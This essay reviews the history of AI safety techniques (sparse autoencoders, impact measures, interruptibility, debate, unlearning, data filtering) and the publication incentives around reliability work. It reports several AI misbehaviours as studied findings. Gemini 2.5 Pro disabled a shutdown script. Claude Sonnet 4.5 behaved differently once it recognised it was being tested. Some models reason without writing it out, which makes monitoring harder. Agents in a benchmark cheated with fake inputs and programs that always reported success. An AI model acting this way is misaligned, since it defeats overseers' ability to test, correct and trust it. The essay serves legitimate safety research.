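Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Cammarata describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

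A sparse autoencoder takes an internal state, x, and turns it into a much longer list of numbers, f, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original state from that list. If the rebuilt state is x̂, the basic version is trained to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum penalises the autoencoder for using many components at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the autoencoder could copy the state perfectly without separating anything.

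The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of components. If a state consists of a single component with a strength of 10, and λ is 2, the loss is (10 − f)² + 2f, which is smallest when f is 9. At this λ, the autoencoder completely misses a component with a strength of 1 or less. Researchers worked hard on designs that reduce such errors. Kramár and others at Google DeepMind posted two of them, Gated and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders.

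### The excitement of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, reported splitting the 512 neurons in one layer of a tiny language model into thousands of components, most of which people could interpret. Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million components. Some seemed to represent deception or flaws in computer code. When the researchers amplified a component for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in answers about other subjects, which was good evidence that the components affected behaviour.

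These results encouraged hopes of a complete catalogue of a model's concepts that safety researchers could search for signs of deception. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The wider field of reverse-engineering neural networks grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, for a podcast.

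Researchers mostly judged a new autoencoder design by its reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity (roughly, how few components were active at once). The error was easy to measure, but nobody knew how small it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

Some ways of reporting the error also made it look small. Researchers often put the rebuilt states back into the model and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. Suppose its prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 if they set the layer to zero, and is 2.2 with the rebuilt states. They could say that the autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss, since (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0) is 0.98. But a model with a whole layer set to zero is nearly useless, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

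Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a more demanding comparison. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders usually made a model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed and called the usual percentages misleadingly big. Researchers had been competing for months to improve the quality of autoencoders, but Nanda replied that they didn't yet know how to evaluate it.

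### Losing to simple methods

In early 2025 several groups asked whether sparse autoencoders could do any useful task better than simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting a concept in a model's internal states and of steering the model towards it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. Taking the difference between average internal states with and without the concept worked very well for detection.

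Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders in conditions where their readable components ought to help, such as when training examples are very scarce or many labels are wrong. They trained probes on 113 datasets, using either these components or the model's ordinary internal states. The component probes did better on some datasets, but with so many datasets, this would sometimes happen by chance even if the components added nothing. The researchers therefore compared a toolkit of ordinary methods with the same toolkit plus sparse autoencoders, and found that adding them didn't consistently improve results.

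The same researchers explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results repeatedly misled them. Each time, the advantage of sparse autoencoders disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to perform better, and their earlier post on the subject had been substantially less negative. Weak comparisons had also produced illusory progress in metric learning, but the sparse autoencoder researchers found the problem in their own work within months.

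*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reports Google DeepMind's own test. They wanted to detect harmful requests even when the user had added a jailbreak. They expected a probe that used only a few readable components to work better on unfamiliar data, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. To check, they trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The data also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

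Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A probe on a single autoencoder component couldn't fit even the training examples well. With about 20 components, a probe did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the states rebuilt by the autoencoders than on the original ones, so the autoencoders had probably discarded relevant information.

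Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that this test was unfair. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might fail it, because a detector that depends on a few readable concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better than one that depends on many. Marks preferred tasks in which a person reads the components and removes those that a detector shouldn't use, such as gender in a program that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. But Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

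Nanda answered that this one experiment had not decided the matter, because attempts at other tasks had also failed and most of the successes seemed contrived. This argument is stronger than the probing result alone, though the failures are not entirely independent evidence. For example, Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both probing studies.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors" with sparse autoencoders. They had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether the method could produce readable descriptions of a model. They learned much more from proxy tasks, and they think they would have progressed faster if they had used such tasks from the start instead of reconstruction error and sparsity.

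Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from two prompts, one about a test and one about a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, despite years of work on finding cleaner concepts.

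Nanda argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple methods work better when researchers are looking for a known concept, but that sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when researchers have no hypothesis about what is happening. Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers find a goal deliberately hidden in a model and signs that models plan ahead. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, including whether they ended with brackets. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them a valuable tool and described a new variant.

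Poor use of the method may also explain part of the bad result. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) chose SAE features by their effect on the model's output rather than by what activated them, which made steering two to three times as effective. So one negative benchmark was not enough to rule the method out, though researchers did learn from it what to fix.

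The novelty norm probably contributed to the delay in testing. Each new design that lowered the error could support a paper, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that there were surprisingly few negative results. Smith and colleagues didn't consider their findings a good fit for a paper and posted them on a forum. But ICML accepted the negative study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so careful testing could earn ordinary academic credit. Google DeepMind's researchers also needed papers less than doctoral students do, and still pursued the wrong measure for months. They describe a strong bias in their field, including in themselves, towards fancy and intellectually satisfying methods, and new publication rules would not necessarily change that.

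The negative results were useful to developers. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and suggested using them as monitors that need little compute. Kramár, a co-author, later worked on the probes that Google deployed for Gemini. Subhash Kantamneni, first author on the negative probing study, later helped develop Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. With those too, low reconstruction error did not guarantee a true explanation.

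Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking full explanations over the following year. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that current safety work increasingly needed interpretability, partly to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of its thinking. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a main defence.

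This change fits the view that what gets finished depends on what developers need. It is weaker evidence that full explanation is impossible, since a team can drop a long-term goal because something else has become urgent. If Cammarata is right that superposition was largely a mistake, much of the original reason for using sparse autoencoders also disappears.

### Impact measures and safe interruptibility

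An AI system that pursues a narrow goal may do damage that nobody thought to forbid. In a simple test world, for example, a program can reach its destination sooner by pushing a box into a corner, where nothing can move it again. Impact measures are meant to discourage such damage without a list of every kind. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a measure that penalises a program for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

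Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the program some extra goals, which can be random. They then penalise actions that change how well it could achieve them. In simplified form, an action a has the score

score(a) = R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where R is the ordinary reward and Qᵢ is how well the program could achieve extra goal i afterwards. Suppose the quick route past the box earns 10 and changes the other values by 3 on average, while a slower route earns 8 and changes them by 0.5. If λ is 1, the scores are 7 and 7.5, so the program takes the slower route. If λ is 0.5, they are 8.5 and 7.75, and it traps the box. Somebody has to choose λ, and if it is too high the program will do nothing at all.

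*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to larger worlds based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. One random extra goal was enough to reduce side effects considerably. Using the method in a commercial product would be a much bigger step. A coding agent's users and servers keep changing things while the agent does nothing, so even the effect of doing nothing, which the formula requires, is hard to calculate. Impact measures still seem to be confined to research. Developers can instead tell an agent in words what not to damage, and limit the files and accounts it can reach.

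Safe interruptibility has a similar history. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or do more valuable work outside, where people have to stop it whenever it rains. Suppose a dry day outside earns a reward of 10, a rainy day outside earns nothing because of the interruption, and a day inside earns 6. If it rains half the time, going outside earns 5 on average, so the robot learns to avoid interruption by staying inside, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some common learning methods ignore interruptions in the long run, and that others need only a small change to do the same.

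The result was about programs that keep learning while people interrupt them, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed while customers use it. But language models can still resist being shut down. Nanda and colleagues investigated a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had maths problems to finish and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model in one test and is far from a guarantee. It does show why a developer might try clearer instructions before a method based on a theorem.

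### Debate between AIs

People may eventually have to judge answers from AI systems that know much more than they do. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which was more truthful and useful. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

Suppose a system claims to have a correct argument of a million steps, too long for anyone to read. Its opponent says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has to check only one step. In complexity theory, a judge who can check only short proofs can settle problems in NP, while perfectly played debates in front of the same judge can settle those in PSPACE, a class most researchers believe is far larger.

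The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" was much more modest than the paper's proposal. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when two opponents took turns revealing them.

Later trials used text, with mixed results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from very short debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters could quote from a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tried a wider range of questions.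 Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but when everyone had the same information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This matters because a judge of more capable systems will often have the text but be unable to follow the argument.

A related gap in the theory is that the honest debater may not be able to find the faulty step. If a debater knows that the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument is wrong but not where the mistake is, they can only guess, with a one in a thousand chance of being right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a version of debate that avoids this problem under certain assumptions. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate, including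 that systems trained to win debates become honest.

Debate still appears to be a research programme in 2026, and no large developer seems to use it in routine training or pre-release checks. More trials would help, but the method also needs theoretical work that nobody has finished. Better rewards for reliability studies would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Unlearning and data filtering

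Unlearning had a quicker and clearer test. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a set of questions about knowledge useful for weapons, along with a method called RMU for removing that knowledge from a finished model. RMU adjusts the model to minimise

loss = ‖M(harmful text) − c·u‖² + α‖M(ordinary text) − M₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here M is the internal state of the model being changed, M₀ is that of the original, u is a random direction, and c and α are fixed numbers. The model's internal states become meaningless when it reads about a dangerous subject and stay much the same otherwise. One model's score on the biology questions fell from 64% to 31% (guessing would get 25%), while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about a point.

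The unlearning formula rewards a model for scrambling its internal states, which isn't quite the same as removing the knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that further training on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous abilities. The retest took fairly little effort and produced a publishable attack. Academic incentives worked well here, because they led researchers to expose the weakness in the same year as the original paper.

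Filtering the training data has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which dangerous material had been removed. The models still lacked much of the removed knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt. A developer also has to decide what to filter before an expensive training run, and can't easily correct the decision afterwards.

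Developers do filter training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filters to keep hazardous biological knowledge out of two open-weight models. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than specialised biology, because a good programmer can work out many attacks from ordinary knowledge of software.

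Moonshot had a particular reason to try, because anyone can now download the model's weights and the company can't rely on detectors that run on its own servers. Even a partial safeguard may be worth having if it stays in the model, and the evidence that it does is currently much stronger for filtering than for unlearning.

### Why these methods stalled

Developers often keep testing a method after they adopt it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, reports that the company built an automated system to attack its classifiers and compared the system's results with those of paid outside attackers from April to September 2026. Nobody was similarly committed to the methods that stalled.

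| Method | First shown | Who did the reliability work | Outcome by December 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 2017 | Mostly OpenAI | Routine training | Makes models more useful |
| Constitutional classifiers | 2025 | Anthropic, with outside attackers | Live traffic | Company policy required stronger safeguards |
| Activation probes | 2016 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, academics | Live traffic | Very cheap |
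| Natural language autoencoders | 2026 | Anthropic, then outsiders | Pre-release checks | Suggest causes nobody had thought of |
| Data filtering | No single first paper | Developers, non-profit and government researchers | Training of some models | Harder to undo than unlearning |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | Google DeepMind, academics | A tool for exploration | Lost to simple methods on known concepts |
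| Unlearning | 2024 (RMU) | Academics who attacked it | Still exploratory | Removed knowledge comes back |
| Debate | 2018 | Developers, academics, a government institute | Research only | Theory unfinished, trials mixed |
| Impact measures | 2018 | Very few, in simulations | Research only | None stated |
| Safe interruptibility | 2016 | Very few, in simulations | Research only | None stated |

Ten hand-picked cases can't establish how common each explanation is. A method that one person published and everyone forgot would be the best evidence against the novelty norm, but such methods are also the least likely to have a documented history. Many of the reasons come from the developers, who may prefer to say that a method failed rather than that it cost too much. Where the table gives no reason, any explanation is a guess.

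With those reservations, the best explanation for why unlearning was not adopted is that it did not work. When researchers tested it, the removed knowledge came back. Sparse autoencoders also failed at the tasks developers most wanted them for, and the lack of early testing wasted more time. A comparison with linear probes in early 2024 might have saved Google DeepMind much of a year. Neither method stalled for lack of studies confirming that it worked.

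Debate is still an unfinished method, and cost may also become a problem, since each judgement requires several rounds of argument. Safe interruptibility seems most likely to be unused because it isn't needed, as the theorem dealt with a kind of learning that commercial chatbots mostly don't do while in use.

Impact measures are the method most likely to have stalled for lack of reliability work. Developers had little use for them in 2018, but agents can now delete files and send emails, which makes side effects a practical problem. A university group could give an open-weight agent realistic tasks on an isolated computer and compare an impact penalty with a plain instruction to leave everything else alone. If the instruction worked as well, developers would have lost little by ignoring impact measures.

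## Whether new publication rules change what researchers do

Conferences and journals have tried for years to give researchers more credit for comparisons like that one. The best evidence that new rules can change what researchers publish comes from psychology, where some journals offer registered reports. Reviewers judge a study's question and planned method before anyone knows the results. If they approve, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the outcome, so the researchers have much less to gain from a positive result.

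*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Authors chose the format themselves, though, so the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. A psychologist who wants to repeat a famous experiment and expects it to fail has a good reason to get the plan approved first. If t is the share of hypotheses that are true, and w is the chance of detecting a true one, the share of positive results with honest reporting is

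positive share = t × w + (1 − t) × 0.05

because a standard test also finds an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. If w is 85%, authors whose hypotheses are true half the time should get 45% positive results, and authors who are right nine times in ten should get 77%. Selection could therefore explain much of the gap. But even authors who were always right would get only 85%, so it can't explain the 96% unless ordinary studies are far more powerful than reviews of psychology have found. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports suffer less from selective publication, false positives or both.

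*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) set out to make a closer comparison by matching each registered report with a similar ordinary paper. Matching removes some differences between the groups, but it can't easily remove differences in how much researchers doubted their own hypotheses.

Registered reports could also make reliability work much less risky for researchers such as the doctoral student choosing between prototypes and year-long reliability studies. If reviewers accept a quarter of plans, each plan takes her a month to write, and each approved study takes eleven more months, she can expect nearly three accepted papers in four years instead of one, ignoring the wait for decisions. The format would be harder to enforce in AI than in psychology, because an author can often run the experiment in an afternoon and write the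 plan afterwards.

### Sharing code, and a journal that doesn't require novelty

Machine learning conferences first changed their rules on reporting. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged, but did not require, researchers to share the code for accepted papers. Joelle Pineau and the other organisers later reported that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before. Sharing was already becoming more common, so some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, and there was no comparison group to show how much. Still, such a large rise in one year suggests that researchers respond when organisers ask for something that takes little effort.

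Authors might respond much less to a request for failure rates than to a request for code, because measuring a failure rate can take a year, while sharing code may take a few days. Shared code mainly helps others reproduce results, and rerunning it won't reveal data leakage.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) dropped novelty as a requirement for acceptance. Its reviewers decide whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, so a careful test of an old method can qualify. To give journal papers more visibility, NeurIPS lets some authors present them at the conference. Of the 88 papers it chose for 2026, 64 came from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026), and several of these present new methods. Researchers can publish reliability studies under TMLR's criteria, but they still need a reason to do them.

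### Sixteen reproductions

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Pineau launched in 2018, invites papers that mainly retest other researchers' work. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that such studies are hard to reward under the usual standard of novelty, so the organisers kept adding incentives. Participants could at first publish in a specialist journal, and from 2023 in TMLR. The challenge had its own conference at Princeton in 2025 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. University courses also built their teaching around the challenge, which gave students a reason to do the work even if it wasn't published.

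The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) accepted 16 papers for 2026. The NeurIPS 2026 main track has 7,896 papers (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), or nearly 500 for every reproduction. Judging by their titles, four of the 16 are about interpretability, one revisits a defence against malicious image editing, and none seems to test a detector of harmful requests. In two cases, two teams retested the same paper, which is useful because a single attempt may fail through the retesters' own mistake.

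Sixteen is a small response to eight years of growing incentives, but the number understates how much retesting goes on. Authors had to get their papers into TMLR first, and some publish retests in the main track or elsewhere. The reproducibility track's scope also excludes a good deal of safety research. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to claims published since 2025 in leading machine learning conferences and journals, so it wouldn't cover a new test of the impact measures from 2018 or of a technique that a developer has described only on its own website.

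The papers appear in TMLR rather than the NeurIPS proceedings, so a hiring committee might give them less weight than main-track papers. The organisers welcome papers that only confirm earlier results, but the submissions they found most insightful also tested claims in new settings and added "novel insights".

### Tests, negative results and refutations

Researchers responded much more strongly when NeurIPS created a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. According to NeurIPS, submissions grew quickly, reaching 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, roughly a tenth as many as the main track received. One likely reason is that a benchmark is new work, and the people who use it usually cite it. Someone who confirms a published failure rate can expect far fewer citations.

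In 2026 this NeurIPS track became the Evaluations & Datasets track. As in the main track, a paper doesn't need a new method to count as original. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that exposing failure modes is just as valuable, and that an analysis of a benchmark doesn't have to beat earlier results. One category covers reproducing, auditing and stress-testing evaluations. A study that ran a known detector on 3,000 difficult requests might fit there, though it would probably have to offer a lesson about evaluating detectors and not simply measure this one.

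NeurIPS now has authors in its main track choose among five types of contribution, including negative results, but it sets a high bar for their significance and originality. One of the two papers it gives as examples proved that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. The other showed that a standard explanation of why models work on new data couldn't account for neural networks. A finding that a published detector misses 12% of harmful requests in Portuguese would be useful to a developer but might well not be original enough.

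Another of the five types is for highly novel ideas that nobody could fully validate in a single paper. The new rules thus also allow for first demonstrations, as defenders of novelty would want, and may even increase the number of unfinished techniques.

In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and others proposed a more direct remedy, a "refutations and critiques" track for papers showing that published claims are wrong or misleading. The new reproducibility track partly serves this purpose. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch won one of its outstanding paper awards for a critique of a method for choosing a language model's next word. A track only for refutations would help developers avoid bad techniques, but it would give researchers little reason to report that a technique held up, which developers also need to know before relying on it.

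### A code for safety research

Navaie, whose pilot study found no independent checks cited in ten alignment papers, proposes stricter rules for safety research in particular. The code has eight principles. A scorer gives each paper 0 for a principle if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if the paper meets the standard. Navaie tried this on eight influential papers and reported average scores for each research area, which give these averages for all eight papers:

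| Principle | What it asks of researchers | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than the measurements support | 1.00 |
| Decision relevance | Explain what readers may and may not conclude | 1.00 |
| Transparency | Share code, data and tests, or justify withholding them | 0.63 |
| Independent verification | Have another team check the main claim | 0.63 |
| Hostile testing | Try systematically to make the method fail | 0.50 |
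| Lasting records | Keep versions of code and data that others can find | 0.38 |
| Full reporting | Include failures, funding and conflicts of interest | 0 |
| Uncertainty accounting | List assumptions, unknowns and remaining risks | 0 |

The reported averages for independent verification are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four areas, although Navaie writes that it scored near zero in all of them. Full reporting and uncertainty accounting are the measures that scored at or near zero. A verification score of 1 can reflect only the original team's good checks of its own work, so outside checks may still have been rare.

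A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with the first on 20 of 24 scores. This is some evidence that different people can apply the code the same way. The agreement doesn't show that high-scoring papers contain better techniques, a question Navaie leaves to later studies.

Four of the eight papers are about training models on people's preferences or on written principles. They include the work by Christiano, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues that led to InstructGPT. All four scored zero on full reporting, hostile testing and uncertainty accounting, yet OpenAI made training on human feedback standard in its products. Evidently, a developer may adopt a method even when the paper describing it scores poorly.

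The code has lighter requirements for exploratory work, which are meant to protect new ideas. Researchers doing this work mainly have to label their guesses, record what they are unsure of and disclose conflicts of interest. Only claims used to justify deployment or policy decisions have to meet all eight principles. Researchers can also show dangerous details privately to approved checkers, which partly addresses the worry that publishing a defence helps attackers.

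Navaie argues that a developer who adopts the code alone, and so submits its safety claims to hostile replication, will lose time to rivals who don't. One proposed solution is for conferences to require the checks for acceptance, so that every author has to spend time on them.

A conference that required extra checks on its own could lose papers, because authors can submit elsewhere. If the checks lengthen a project from four months to six, a research group can finish two papers a year instead of three. If acceptance rates are equal, the group will do better at another conference unless people value one paper at the strict conference as much as one and a half elsewhere. The big conferences could prevent this by adopting the requirement together, but a developer could still avoid the checks by publishing on its own website.

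Funding might work better than a mandate. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims. A team could then afford a year of testing even if the result never appeared at a major conference. Navaie also wants a lottery to select some important claims for independent checking, so that a developer can't avoid checks on its strongest claims by presenting them as less important. Nobody has yet compared research done under the code with similar research done without it.

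### More papers than reviewers can check

Conferences are trying to raise standards while submissions grow very quickly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. The papers had 75,000 different authors, and the programme committee tripled to 28,000 people.

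ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Spending one extra hour per review to check code or an error rate would have taken about 40 people a full working year, and an hour is far too short to repeat most experiments.

Overworked reviewers may rely on what they can judge quickly. A reviewer can often tell from the introduction whether a method is new, but has to read the whole experimental section to judge whether 3,000 trials were independent. Growth in submissions could therefore strengthen the novelty norm even as official guidelines weaken it.

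AI can take over some of the reviewing. For its 2026 conference, AAAI used a system based on GPT-5 to review 22,977 papers in less than a day. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews for their assessment of technical accuracy but thought the system overemphasized minor faults. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who responded said an AI review had changed their evaluation, while more than half said it had not.

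AI reviewers seem much worse at deciding what to accept. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four accepted nearly all the manuscripts, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. Newer models may be stricter. If these strengths and weaknesses persist, AI reviewers would be more useful for reviewing reliability studies, where most of the work is checking accuracy, than for choosing among new ideas.

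### Letting AI agents do the retests

AI agents could change the incentives more than any new track by greatly reducing the effort needed for reliability work. In the best paper in the 2026 reproducibility track, Pascal Iversen and colleagues used agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers. In April 2026 Anthropic described its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out safety research.

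Agents can also do some of the tedious engineering that follows a first demonstration. In Sokolov and Kogan's Embedded Arena test, agents had to fit image-recognition models onto tiny, low-power chips. When the agents learned only whether each run had passed or failed, they never got one widely used type of object detector to work. When they received measurements from the chip, 27.5% of their attempts succeeded. On one chip, the best agent's detector scored 18.0 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 14.2 for a human expert's.

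Some of the agents cheated by switching off the camera, supplying fake inputs or writing a program that always reported success. An agent told to reproduce a paper could also cheat, for example by copying the published figure into its results. Someone would have to check for this, just as Google's researchers had to notice that their automated search for attacks on probes was counting crashes as successes.

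The checking could be a large job. If agents retested all 7,896 main-track papers at $100 each, the total cost would be about $790,000. If 30% of the papers had a serious fault, and the agents found 80% of those faults but also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound papers, they would flag about 2,170 papers, around 280 of them wrongly. A conference could easily afford the computing, but it would need people to review the flagged papers and hear the authors' replies.

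Retests that are easy to run might also lose their value as publications. In Kohrt's corrected version of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, laboratories turned to replication when it was easy to publish, then put less and less effort into it. A conference that credits every retest an agent can finish overnight could get thousands of careless ones. It might do better to run the retests itself and attach the results to the original papers, so that reliability work depends less on what earns researchers credit.

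Agents can do this for techniques that work on open-weight models, but they can't give outsiders access to a developer's live traffic. They are also likely to test what is easy to score. An agent can quickly count how many harmful requests a probe misses, but neither agents nor people can reliably score whether a model would behave well if it knew nobody was testing it.

### From better reporting to deployment

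The reforms with measured effects changed what researchers report. Authors shared more code after 2019, and registered reports in psychology contained fewer positive findings. Nobody seems to have traced a developer's decision to deploy or drop a safety technique to any of these reforms. Such an effect could easily go unnoticed, since a developer who abandons a method after reading about a failed reproduction has no reason to announce it.

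Better reporting should help developers most when they are choosing between methods that meet the same need at a similar price. It would have made little difference to OpenAI's decision to hold back its text watermark in 2024, because the company already had its own test results. A conference also cannot require developers to use the methods that pass its checks.

A direct test would compare techniques that outsiders had retested with similar techniques that nobody had retested, and count how many of each were in use a few years later. If retesting raised the chance of deployment from 5% to 15%, researchers would need about 140 techniques in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2026 reproducibility track has about five papers on interpretability or defences against misuse, and at that rate retesting 140 techniques would take 28 years. AI agents could retest them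 much faster, but developers would also have to disclose which techniques they use.
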